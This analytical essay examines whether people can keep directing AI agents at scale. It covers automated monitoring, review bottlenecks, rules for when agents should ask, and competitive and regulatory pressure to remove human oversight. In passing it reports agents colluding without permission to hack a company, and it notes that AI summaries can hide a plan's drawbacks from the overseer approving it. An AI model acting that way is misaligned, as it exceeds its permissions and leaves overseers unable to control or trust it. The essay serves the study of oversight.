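Someone who works with one AI can stop to form her own view before hearing its advice, but if she runs hundreds of agents, she can't do this for every choice they make and will never see most of their work.

The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform make far more decisions than any person could follow. According to Mint, the company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A person who spent one second on each would need almost 32 years without sleep. Anthropic therefore screens every action automatically before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

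Staff also supervise the agents they use themselves, so people see more of the work than the 50 transcripts. But whoever reads those transcripts relies on software to pick the right one in 2,000.

Agents can also write to each other faster than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would need 583 hours to read them all, or more than 14 working weeks. Keeping up as they arrived would have taken about five people reading around the clock.

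### What happens to review when output doubles

The same shortage of attention appears in ordinary companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product.

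The company reached its target in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
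| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. If the percentages cover the same months as the growth in volume, there were 310 later pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

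Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A reviewer may approve silently after reading the code carefully or without reading it, so the counts don't show how much people still decided.

The code didn't get obviously worse. The share of changes the company reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures could miss defects that surface later or code that becomes hard to maintain. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code, so a team that reviews less may be less able to direct future work, even if it uses software to catch bugs.

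He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound because they studied one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Developers also chose when to start using AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

### From more code to more software

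Extra code is useful only if it ends up in a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools increased commits (saved bundles of changes) by as much as 180 per cent, but projects by 50 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent.

The largest and smallest of these figures cover slightly different tools. The 180 per cent includes agents that work alone, but the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without these agents, the rise in commits is 140 per cent, still far more than 30. Agents that work alongside the developer in real time, the closest thing in the study to live collaboration, increased lines of code by 741 per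 cent and releases by 20 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. For a single stage, with equal weight on both inputs for simplicity, the model gives:

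Y = (½C<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here Y is finished output, C is code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26 per cent, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

This human effort includes testing and polishing a product and finding out whether anyone wants it, as well as oversight. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Developers may also have put more changes into each release. The gap between commits and releases therefore shows that some step after coding is slow, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from human judgment.

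Better agents need help less often, but each request may take longer. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work argues that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that take more human labour to fix. For example, if ten interventions of 6 minutes become five of 15, total human time rises from 60 minutes to 75. The argument is one researcher's judgment, not a measurement, though it fits the subtler mistakes that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview.

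Academic publishing may have the same problem. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, and expects AI to eventually both write and review papers.

### Plans, checkpoints and summaries

A person can check only a small part of the work, so which part she checks matters a great deal. She could approve each agent's plan before the agent starts. At 240 words a minute, she can read ten 240-word plans in ten minutes, and a correction at that point wastes no finished work. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they have more to add at the planning stage. But an agent may learn something halfway through that makes the plan unworkable. Her approval then means little unless the agent comes back to her when it departs from the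 plan.

She can also have agents stop for her approval before any step that can't be undone. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to move a shop's customer records to a new system, and five of them are irreversible, such as emailing every customer or deleting the old records. At a minute each, checking all 1,000 steps would take nearly 17 hours, while checking those five would take five minutes. She is also more likely to read five requests carefully than a thousand.

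It is hard to know which steps are irreversible. A wrong price in a draft catalogue is easy to correct until a customer places an order. The timing of a request for approval also matters. Suppose an AI agent is moving a shop to a new system. If it asks the owner for permission to delete the old records after the whole shop has switched, she can still say no, but she can no longer easily reject the new system. To give her a real choice, the agent has to ask before the switch, even though each step of the switch is reversible by itself.

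Between checkpoints, she will mostly rely on summaries, which AI also has to write if there are hundreds of agents. To find out what the summaries leave out, she can read some of the original records, chosen at random. If a share f of the records contains a certain kind of problem and she reads n of them, her chance of seeing at least one example is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If a problem appears in 1 per cent of records, she has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it by reading 50 at random, and a 95 per cent chance by reading 300. If it appears in one record out of 10,000, reading 300 gives her only about a 3 per cent chance. Random reading therefore works for common faults, but to find rare and serious ones she needs something that searches for them, like Anthropic's monitors, and then she depends on how well it searches.

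### When should an agent ask?

An agent can also draw her attention to a choice by asking about it. It should ask when p × L > c, the same rule used to decide when an AI should warn someone about her own mistake. Here p is the chance that the agent will make a mistake if it decides alone, so p × L is the expected loss from not asking.

If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of making an error that would cost 2,000 dollars, the expected loss is 100 dollars. If interrupting a person to ask costs 20 dollars, asking saves 80 dollars on average. At these costs, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1 per cent.

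The rule assumes that she answers correctly. In 100 choices like this one, the agent alone would make five mistakes. If she corrects four of them but gets one wrong that the agent would have got right, her answers prevent a net three mistakes, which saves 6,000 dollars, while the interruptions cost 2,000 dollars. If she is tired and gets four such choices wrong, the company still spends 2,000 dollars on interruptions but has as many mistakes as before.

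Interruptions also cost more as the number of agents grows. Suppose 1,000 agents each have one question a day that passes the test, and each question takes her 10 minutes. Answering them all would take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. She can answer only 48 in eight hours, so she should take those with the highest p × L. Each question she answers then costs her the value of the one it displaces. If answering another agent's question would save 500 dollars, she should skip the one in the example, even though it easily passes the test by itself. Somebody has to rank the questions from all the agents together, because a single agent has no information about how busy she is.

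### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if the estimate of p is reliable. When a well-calibrated model assigns choices a 5 per cent chance of error, about 5 per cent of them turn out to be wrong. Suppose an overconfident agent estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of error when the real chance is 5 per cent. It calculates an expected loss of 10 dollars, so it acts without asking. Over 100 such choices, it saves 2,000 dollars in interruptions but loses 10,000 dollars through mistakes.

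An agent with too little confidence asks too many questions. If it asks about choices with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, each question costs 20 dollars and saves 2 on average. People may also stop reading the questions, much as Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands after many requests. Training a model to ask more doesn't necessarily help, since the CollabLLM model asked for clarification more often on clear questions as well as ambiguous ones.

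An agent makes some mistakes without doing the calculation, because it doesn't detect that it has a choice. For example, nothing about a field called "time_started" obviously shows that its meaning changed two years ago. A company can partly compensate by estimating p from its own records instead of the model's confidence. If a third of past reports using that database were wrong, the agent should ask about the database, however confident the model seems.

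The rule can also fail when an agent makes many small choices. Suppose an agent gives a voucher to each of 5,000 customers who complained about late parcels. There is a 2 per cent chance that the company would rather pay refunds, in which case each voucher is a 50-dollar mistake. Asking the company costs 20 dollars and the expected loss is only 1 dollar per complaint, so the agent never asks. But all 5,000 choices depend on the same assumption, so a single question would avoid a total expected loss of 5,000 dollars. The agent should therefore apply the rule to the policy behind its choices rather than to each choice separately.

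Sometimes there is no single assumption to ask about. A rota system might move nurses off weekend shifts one at a time. Each move is minor and has a good reason, but after the thirtieth the ward has too few staff to open. To prevent this, the manager needs to set a limit on the total, such as a minimum number of nurses per ward, which ordinary software can check after every change.

Even when the agent asks, the person has to rely on its description of the choice. If the rota system asks "Shall I use plan B, which cuts overtime by 12 per cent?", the manager may agree without learning that plan B closes a ward. She would then have approved the plan without making the more important decision, whether to close the ward.

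A summary with a serious gap can look complete. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers chose the relevant papers and had an AI write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of the papers. The researchers could catch this because they knew which papers they had assigned. Someone relying on the review to learn which papers existed would not have noticed. It therefore helps to check a summary against a list from a source other than the AI that wrote it, such as the hospital's list of wards.

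A second AI can help but is not an independent check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, with 45 scientists as judges. When an AI reviewer raised a point that the human reviewers had missed, the point was correct 81.8 per cent of the time. But AI reviewers' specific criticisms overlapped by 20.9 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. Three AI summaries could likewise all omit the same thing, and their agreement would make people less likely to suspect the omission.

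*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who received AI reviews in a trial at the AAAI-26 conference. Of the respondents, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

### The comparison with managers

The head of a company with 30,000 employees can't follow their work either, but she can still be its main decision maker. She sets goals and budgets, chooses the people who report to her, and limits what each of them can spend or sign without approval. Auditors check some of what she hears. In the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of a knowledge hierarchy, as Demirer and colleagues describe it, less knowledgeable workers handle routine tasks and pass exceptions to more knowledgeable ones. People already direct work they can't observe, through reports and meetings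 that convey very little of it.

In some ways, agents are easier to direct than employees. Anthropic screens everything its agents do before they do it, which no company does with its staff. A manager can give the same task to two agents and compare the results, or plant a mistake to see whether they report it. She can also replay a failed job from its records, whereas an employee may not remember why he did something.

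But a company has people at every level who understand the work below them. If each manager can properly supervise ten agents or ten other managers, 30,000 agents need 3,000 managers at the lowest level and more than 300 above them. A company that used agents to save labour is unlikely to hire that many managers. If AI takes over the middle levels, the person at the top learns about AI's work only from other AI.

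The exceptions also have to reach the right person. A junior employee who can't handle a task often knows it and has a reason to say so, because he may get the blame, whereas an overconfident agent carries on. Employees also differ in training and experience, so one may notice what another missed, while thousands of agents may run on the same model and miss the same things.

Managers also judge work by signs of effort. Kostakos points out that academic reviewers used clear prose and thorough description as evidence of clear thinking and careful methods. This worked reasonably well while good writing took effort, but an AI can produce a polished report on careless work with no extra effort. A manager who has relied on such signs will need to check the work itself more often, and there will be more work to check.

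Speed may be the biggest difference. A monthly meeting can keep a department on course because the department can't do much harm in a month, but the 1,200 OpenAI agents needed only days to do serious harm. Expertise matters too, as Anthropic found with coding agents, and someone who manages agents across ten fields won't be an expert in all of them.

Researchers don't yet know how much direction a long project would need. METR's tests include no tasks in which an AI works back and forth with a person. If a model could do a three-year project by METR's measure, researchers still wouldn't know whether it could do so alone or only with the feedback an employee gets from a manager.

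*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether people's oversight of AI research keeps up as AI speeds it up. Anthropic has suggested reporting how much agent activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures would be useful, but a company could monitor everything automatically and review it within seconds while people decided almost nothing. The company could learn more by planting mistakes that matter and counting how many reach a person who understands them and can still prevent the harm.

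### What a wider channel would relieve

A live channel would make it cheaper to ask the manager a question. If she can hear the question, ask about the alternatives and answer aloud, an interruption might cost 5 dollars instead of 20. When an error could lose 2,000 dollars, it would then be worth asking her once the chance of error reached 0.25 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, so she would get a say in more choices. The saving may be smaller in practice, because much of the cost is the time she needs to understand an unfamiliar problem and then return to her own work.

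Faster answers also make checkpoints less of a burden. If an agent waits ten seconds for approval rather than an hour, its owner has less reason to remove the checkpoint. A manager can also question the agent about a summary right away, which gives her some protection against omissions if she suspects one.

A wider channel doesn't let her read faster or give her more hours. While she talks to one agent, she isn't supervising the others. At ten minutes each, she could talk to 48 agents in a working day, and getting through 30,000 would take almost two years without a day off. If she talked to a single coordinating agent instead, she would know only what it told her about the rest.

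A faster connection also doesn't make an agent better at judging when it might be wrong, which depends on how developers train and test it. The agents' owner decides what they may do without her approval, and a company can set those permissions through a text box. One short command can stop all 30,000 agents, as long as the system that runs them enforces it.

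## Would competition let people go on deciding?

A company can give its managers a live channel, a stop command and plenty of time to think, and still remove them from decisions because a rival without managers is faster or cheaper. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later became Thinking Machines' chief scientist, raised this problem more than two years before Thinking Machines announced its interaction model.

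In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk on what he called a preliminary idea, Schulman (2023) assumed that developers had solved alignment well enough for the most powerful AI to do what people intend. Even then, he said, when AI outperforms people at basically every job, people will have strong economic incentives to let it make more decisions, until it runs whole companies. Those companies could operate much faster than companies run by people, and they would be easier to manage because AI doesn't need the same motivation or pay. He thought the same might happen in militaries and governments.

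Nothing has to malfunction for people to lose their place in this way. Owners hand over one decision after another because each handover pays.

### Schulman's leash

Others had suggested slowing or pausing development, or avoiding kinds of training that might be dangerous. Schulman considered these proposals flawed and added one that he called "deeply flawed in its own ways". Under his proposal, developers would build capable systems to ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. He called this a leash, though the model itself would enforce it.

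For her approval to count, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, so clicking "OK" wouldn't be enough. The AI might have to teach her the background and even give her a quiz. If a hospital's AI proposed closing a ward at weekends, it would have to explain where the patients would go, what the hospital would save and what the alternatives were. It could go ahead only if the manager understood this and agreed. She would then meet two of the conditions for being the main decision maker, because she would understand the choice and could change it in time. Whether she also set the goals would depend on what the hospital had asked her earlier.

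Schulman thought developers could start on this straight away, because a simple version is useful even with weaker AI. An assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password also protects its user from fraud.

He raised two objections himself. The leash slows work down, so companies would be under a lot of pressure to remove it, even where people should decide. And once regulators became involved, every profession might lobby to keep AI out of its jobs, even those AI should do, as he said the conductors' union had done on New York's subway. He considered the second problem more serious.

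### When the person is the slowest step

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview, Patel pressed Schulman on the first objection. Patel argued that companies that don't keep people in the loop wherever oversight matters will outcompete those that do, and that the same goes for countries. He compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When every part of a process but one gets faster, the remaining part increasingly determines how long the whole takes.

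Take a project that needs 100 hours, of which a person spends 10 making decisions while AI can do the work in the other 90. Let H be her hours, A the hours the other work used to take, and s the number of times faster AI does it. If AI could also make her decisions almost instantly, a company that removed her would finish

1 + Hs/A

times as fast as a company that kept her.

| How much faster AI does the other work | Project time with her | Project time without her | Speed gained by removing her |
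|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 100 hours | 90 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 12.1 times |

Her decisions take 10 hours in every row. A rival that does without her gains little at first, but by the last row it can finish 12 projects in the time her company takes to finish one.

If a live channel cut her time from 10 hours to 5, the rival's advantage in the last row would fall from about 12 times to less than 7. A better interface therefore gives companies less reason to remove people. But she still needs time to think, and the rival's advantage grows again as AI gets faster.

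How much speed matters depends on the business. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the extreme case of high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to trade within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast. But a bakery choosing next month's flour supplier gains almost nothing by deciding in a second.

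Companies also have to weigh speed against mistakes. Schulman told Patel that AI-run firms might look better most of the time but occasionally fail badly, and that making people liable for the damage would change the incentives. Suppose a manager's review of each decision costs her company 150 dollars in pay and delay. In one decision out of 100, she stops a mistake that would do 50,000 dollars of damage, so each review prevents 500 dollars of damage on average. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage and its customers the rest, each review saves the company an average of 50 dollars, which is less than it costs, so the company does better without her. If the law makes the company pay for all the damage, each review saves it an average of 500 dollars, so it does better to keep her.

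Liability gives the company a financial reason to keep her only while she catches enough mistakes. If the AI improves so much that she stops only one mistake in 1,000 decisions, her review prevents 50 dollars of damage, and even a fully liable company would save money by removing her.

Rare failures can also come too late to save the careful companies. If an AI-run firm has a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, about four out of five such firms will get through ten years without one, and by then their more careful competitors may have gone out of business.

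### Would people settle for advice?

People could keep making the decisions if AI only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in the early 2010s under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. An "agent AI" would do the same calculation and then act on it.

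Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one about economics and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that people want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at her destination, so an AI that takes her there is worth more to her than one that gives her directions.

The other reason is that acting helps an AI to learn and reason, so restricting it to advice would make the advice worse. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer questions. It can also choose which data to examine, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs.

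This second reason supports giving AI many small choices, but it doesn't show that AI has to make the large ones. An AI system in a hospital could decide which records to read and which rotas to simulate, then wait for the manager's decision before closing a ward. She loses that decision only if waiting for her harms the hospital more than her judgment helps it, which is the economic reason again.

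Limiting AI to advice doesn't guarantee that people make the decisions, either. Gwern observes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. For example, a driver who follows every instruction from her phone is letting the software choose the route, even though she is steering.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual local situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but says "the pressure will always be there". Gwern's example is American drone warfare, where officials insisted that a person would always make the decision while operational demands gradually turned the people involved into rubber stamps.

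### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single companies to economies, cultures and states. They call the process gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from stories in which AI suddenly seizes power. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People control large institutions openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. Institutions also tend to serve people's interests because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
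3. AI increasingly replaces human labour and thinking, and institutions come to need people less.
4. Both kinds of influence then weaken, and changes in one part of society speed up changes in the others.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the process.

Step 2 matters most for the hope that more bandwidth will keep people in charge. A hospital that depends on its nurses has to listen when they say the night shifts are unbearable, because they might leave. If machines later do most of the nursing, the remaining nurses can make the same complaint through the same headsets, at the same bandwidth, but the hospital has much less reason to act on it because they have lost their bargaining power.

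Thinking Machines shares this fear. In its July post, it argues that governments and companies have depended on what individuals can produce, and that once those in power need nothing from people, they lose the incentive to care about people's needs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios leave out conflict. Jedlička objects that in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people, Jedlička argues, notice what is happening to them, form coalitions and demand new policies. They may do so before AI arrives, because they react to what they expect of it, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, for whom a technology opens a door and people decide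 whether to go through it.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a similar reply to the claim that markets will force people to give up control. It argues that an economy ultimately reflects what people value, and that people, institutions and legislators can choose to trade some efficiency for more autonomy. But it also describes concentrated power as a possible "default path", because the chance to gain an economic or military advantage may be hard to resist.

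Both replies show that the outcome isn't inevitable, but neither shows that opposition would succeed. The timing of opposition also matters. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most power to protect their role while companies still depend on them. If they wait until the losses are obvious, they may have little left to bargain with.

### The argument from local knowledge

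Thinking Machines replies that companies which replace people will do worse, so competition favours those that keep them. It argues first that work depends on knowledge that people keep producing as they work. For example, a shopkeeper who moves an item to the front of the shop sees what customers do and changes her mind about the next display. Nobody can write this knowledge into a database once and for all, because it keeps changing. It is also local, since another shop has different customers and aims.

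Thinking Machines combines the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument about why markets do better than central planning. On the company's reading, planners fail however intelligent they are, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, is often out of date by the time it reaches the planners, and may be impossible to put into words. One very intelligent AI in a data centre would have the same problem. The company concludes that AI has to be as widely distributed as the knowledge and work with the people who produce it.

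Thinking Machines gives the example of Toyota, long a leader in factory automation. In 2014 Toyota brought expert craftsmen back onto the production line to develop their skill and knowledge. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that to master a machine, people need enough knowledge and skill to teach it. Thinking Machines infers that human knowledge and machine intelligence improve each other. A company that dismissed its craftsmen would save their wages but stop learning, and its machines would eventually fall behind those of a company that kept its craftsmen.

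Thinking Machines, which doesn't want to preserve human work for its own sake, says that machines should do whatever they can do reliably alone and that a good AI collaborator earns over time the right to act for people. So even by the company's account, people's share of decisions may shrink as AI proves reliable.

The Toyota example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company doesn't compare its results with and without the craftsmen. Also, Kawai's reason for keeping them was that somebody has to teach the machines, and that reason would no longer apply once the craftsmen had nothing left to teach.

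### Learning what people can't explain

A live channel may itself help models learn people's tacit knowledge sooner. People can't write this knowledge down, but they reveal it whenever they choose between two options or correct a mistake. A shopkeeper may be unable to say what makes a good window display, yet she can pick the better of two. A model trained on a few thousand of her choices may be able to predict what she would pick.

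Developers already train chatbots in roughly this way. In the interview with Patel, Schulman said that models trained on people's preferences learn many subtleties that would be hard to put into an instruction manual. He guessed that developers could then condense most of what a model had learned into a fairly short document. If he is right, tacit knowledge can sometimes be written down once a model has learned it.

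He also described how AI companies lose their own tacit knowledge to competitors. Turning a raw model into a good assistant takes skilled people and a lot of know-how that is hard to copy, which gives the leading companies some protection. But a competitor can catch up "to a large extent" by training its own model on the finished assistant's answers, without knowing how the experts did it.

So an hour of live corrections gives the shopkeeper much more say in the work than an approval button would, but it also gives whoever keeps the recording far more material for training her replacement.

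Thinking Machines can reply that a recording goes out of date. How much this protects her depends on how fast her knowledge changes. If an employer captured everything she knew on the day she left, and 2 per cent of what was still correct became obsolete each month, about 78 per cent would be correct a year later. At 20 per cent a month, only about 7 per cent would be. An employer might accept the first figure to save her salary, but not the second.

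### A person, or a camera?

That calculation assumes the AI learns nothing new after she leaves. But an AI that runs the shop can watch sales as they happen, and with a camera it can see which displays make people stop. It can also experiment by changing one display and leaving another alone. Gwern claims that this ability to choose what to find out next gives agents an advantage. Thinking Machines is right that people produce knowledge by doing the work, but an AI that does the work may produce it too.

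Hayek's argument is a good reason to let someone with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" decide, but it doesn't settle whether people will go on deciding. A copy of an AI model in every shop, each with its own data and authority to change prices, would be as decentralised as a shopkeeper in every shop. Hayek's planners couldn't put their own expert in every shop, but a company with cheap AI might be able to.

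Sensors and access still won't give machines all the information people can get. A patient may tell a nurse he trusts that he has stopped taking his tablets, but not tell a machine that records what he says. A supplier may warn an old friend that next week's delivery will be late. The company gets such information only through a relationship between people, so it would lose the information if it removed the person. Researchers could measure how much of a job depends on such knowledge, though patients and suppliers may also come to confide in machines.

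The shopkeeper's aims are different, because she doesn't discover them by looking at the shop. If she owns it, she may close at three to fetch her children, or stock a local author whose books hardly sell. An AI could learn to predict these choices, but they are right because she made them, and it would have to follow her if she changed her mind. This is the best reason to keep her in charge, and it depends on her owning the shop, not on her knowing something the AI doesn't. An employee who runs the same shop for a chain may know the customers just as well, but the chain can overrule her aims or replace her.

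### Who owns the model?

Thinking Machines also wants organisations to own their models and keep adapting them, so that the knowledge they put in doesn't go to an AI laboratory and then to their competitors. In July it released the full weights of its first model so that people could "make it their own" (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). Organisations can tune such models on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Axios also warned that the company's later models might not be open.

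This works well for a shopkeeper who owns her shop. If she also owns the model that learns from her, nobody else can use her corrections to compete with her. She can decide how much to delegate to the model and take the work back when she likes.

Ownership does much less for an employee. If a hospital trains a model on its nurses' corrections, the hospital owns the model and can use it to employ fewer nurses. Ownership protects the hospital from the AI laboratory, but the nurses would need their own claim against the hospital, such as a contract that limits what it may do with the recordings or gives them a share of the savings. Thinking Machines writes about organisations and individuals as owners, but it doesn't say what should happen when the individual works for the organisation.

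Inkling's size is another obstacle. It has 975 billion parameters, far more than a corner shop could run on its own computers. A shop could tune the model through Tinker, Thinking Machines' customisation platform, but would then depend on the company.

Adapting a model may not take much human work, either. Thinking Machines demonstrated customisation by asking Inkling to retrain itself so that it never used the letter "e". A person set the goal and delegated the rest to Inkling, which planned the job, generated the training examples and the test, ran the training and loaded the new weights. But anybody can state that goal in one sentence, so the demonstration doesn't show how a chef's or a nurse's tacit knowledge would get into a model.

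### What Thinking Machines has built since

The company's own products are a small test of where the market pushes developers. In May it complained that laboratories treat autonomous work as a model's most important ability. In November it released Inkling 2 Small, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) on "hundreds of thousands of long-horizon coding tasks", as quoted by The Tribune. The company advertises better performance at long autonomous jobs and says the model checks its work without being asked. Unlike the first Inkling, the model doesn't handle audio, and the company says it hasn't fully optimised it for conversation.

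The training method may also conflict with the July post, in which Thinking Machines criticised laboratories for using one model to produce the training data and rewards for the next, so that each generation inherits the last one's habits. According to The Tribune, the company used synthetic coding tasks and had AI evaluators judge how the model solved problems. If its own earlier models did this work, Thinking Machines has adopted part of the practice it criticised.

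Inkling 2 Small launched with closed weights and was available only through Tinker. The company planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety testing, so the short delay was not a move away from user ownership.

A charitable explanation for the long coding tasks is that the company's live system relies on a capable background model. It needs one because a model fast enough for live conversation can't be particularly intelligent, as the software engineer and blogger Goedecke points out. The background model doesn't need audio. Thinking Machines had already said in its May post that agentic intelligence was "also an essential capability", and listed better background agents among its plans.

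The company may also have been fixing a known weakness. The first Inkling Small nearly matched the larger Inkling overall but did worse on agent-based tasks, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

Both readings fit a single model release, but they predict different next steps. If Inkling 2 Small is meant to run in the background of a live system, the company should soon connect it to an interaction model and show that a person can redirect its long tasks while they run. If autonomous coding simply sells better, the agents will keep improving while the live system stays in preview. Either way, a company unusually committed to live collaboration found it worthwhile to invest heavily in long autonomous work, and other developers have less reason to avoid such work.

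### Rules that keep a person in place

If the market doesn't protect people's role, governments could require companies to keep people involved. Schulman told Patel that if companies without people outcompeted the others, regulators would have to ban running a whole company with no human in the loop. Patel replied that they would first have to define which processes are important enough to need a person, then monitor every company and get every other country to do the same. Schulman agreed that this would be difficult, and said that either all countries would have to accept the rule or the companies that provide the models would have to build it into them.

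Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a narrower duty. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

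A company could formally meet a duty like this and still leave the overseer almost nothing to decide. Suppose an employer's software ranks 1,440 job applications in a day, and one recruiter has the authority to reverse any ranking. In an eight-hour day, she has 20 seconds for each application. If reading one properly takes five minutes, the employer would need 15 recruiters and would lose much of the saving that led it to buy the software. Competition therefore pushes employers towards using just one recruiter, even when the law says she must be able to intervene. Her presence may even do harm, because the employer can blame her for a bad decision she had no time to examine.

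Schulman's quiz would make approval harder to fake, because the recruiter would have to show that she understood the choice. But the same AI would teach her the background and test her on it. Gwern repeats the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive way. The recruiter could then pass the quiz without hearing about the drawback. A regulator would do better to have someone else write the questions, or to plant bad recommendations and see whether she rejects them.

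If every organisation that can train the largest models trained them to ask before consequential actions, the same rule would apply to thousands of companies at once, and none would fall behind its rivals by keeping a person involved. In his interview with Patel, Schulman said that relatively few organisations can train such models, which makes agreement among them seem possible, though he wasn't sure they could keep to it for long.

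But this remedy conflicts with the one that Thinking Machines prefers. A company that owns its model's weights could retrain the model to remove the requests for approval and anything else that slows it down. Thinking Machines concedes that the power to shape a model deeply can also be used for harm, and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away. Until somebody finds one, regulators who want people to keep certain decisions would have to inspect the companies that use AI as well as the few that build it.
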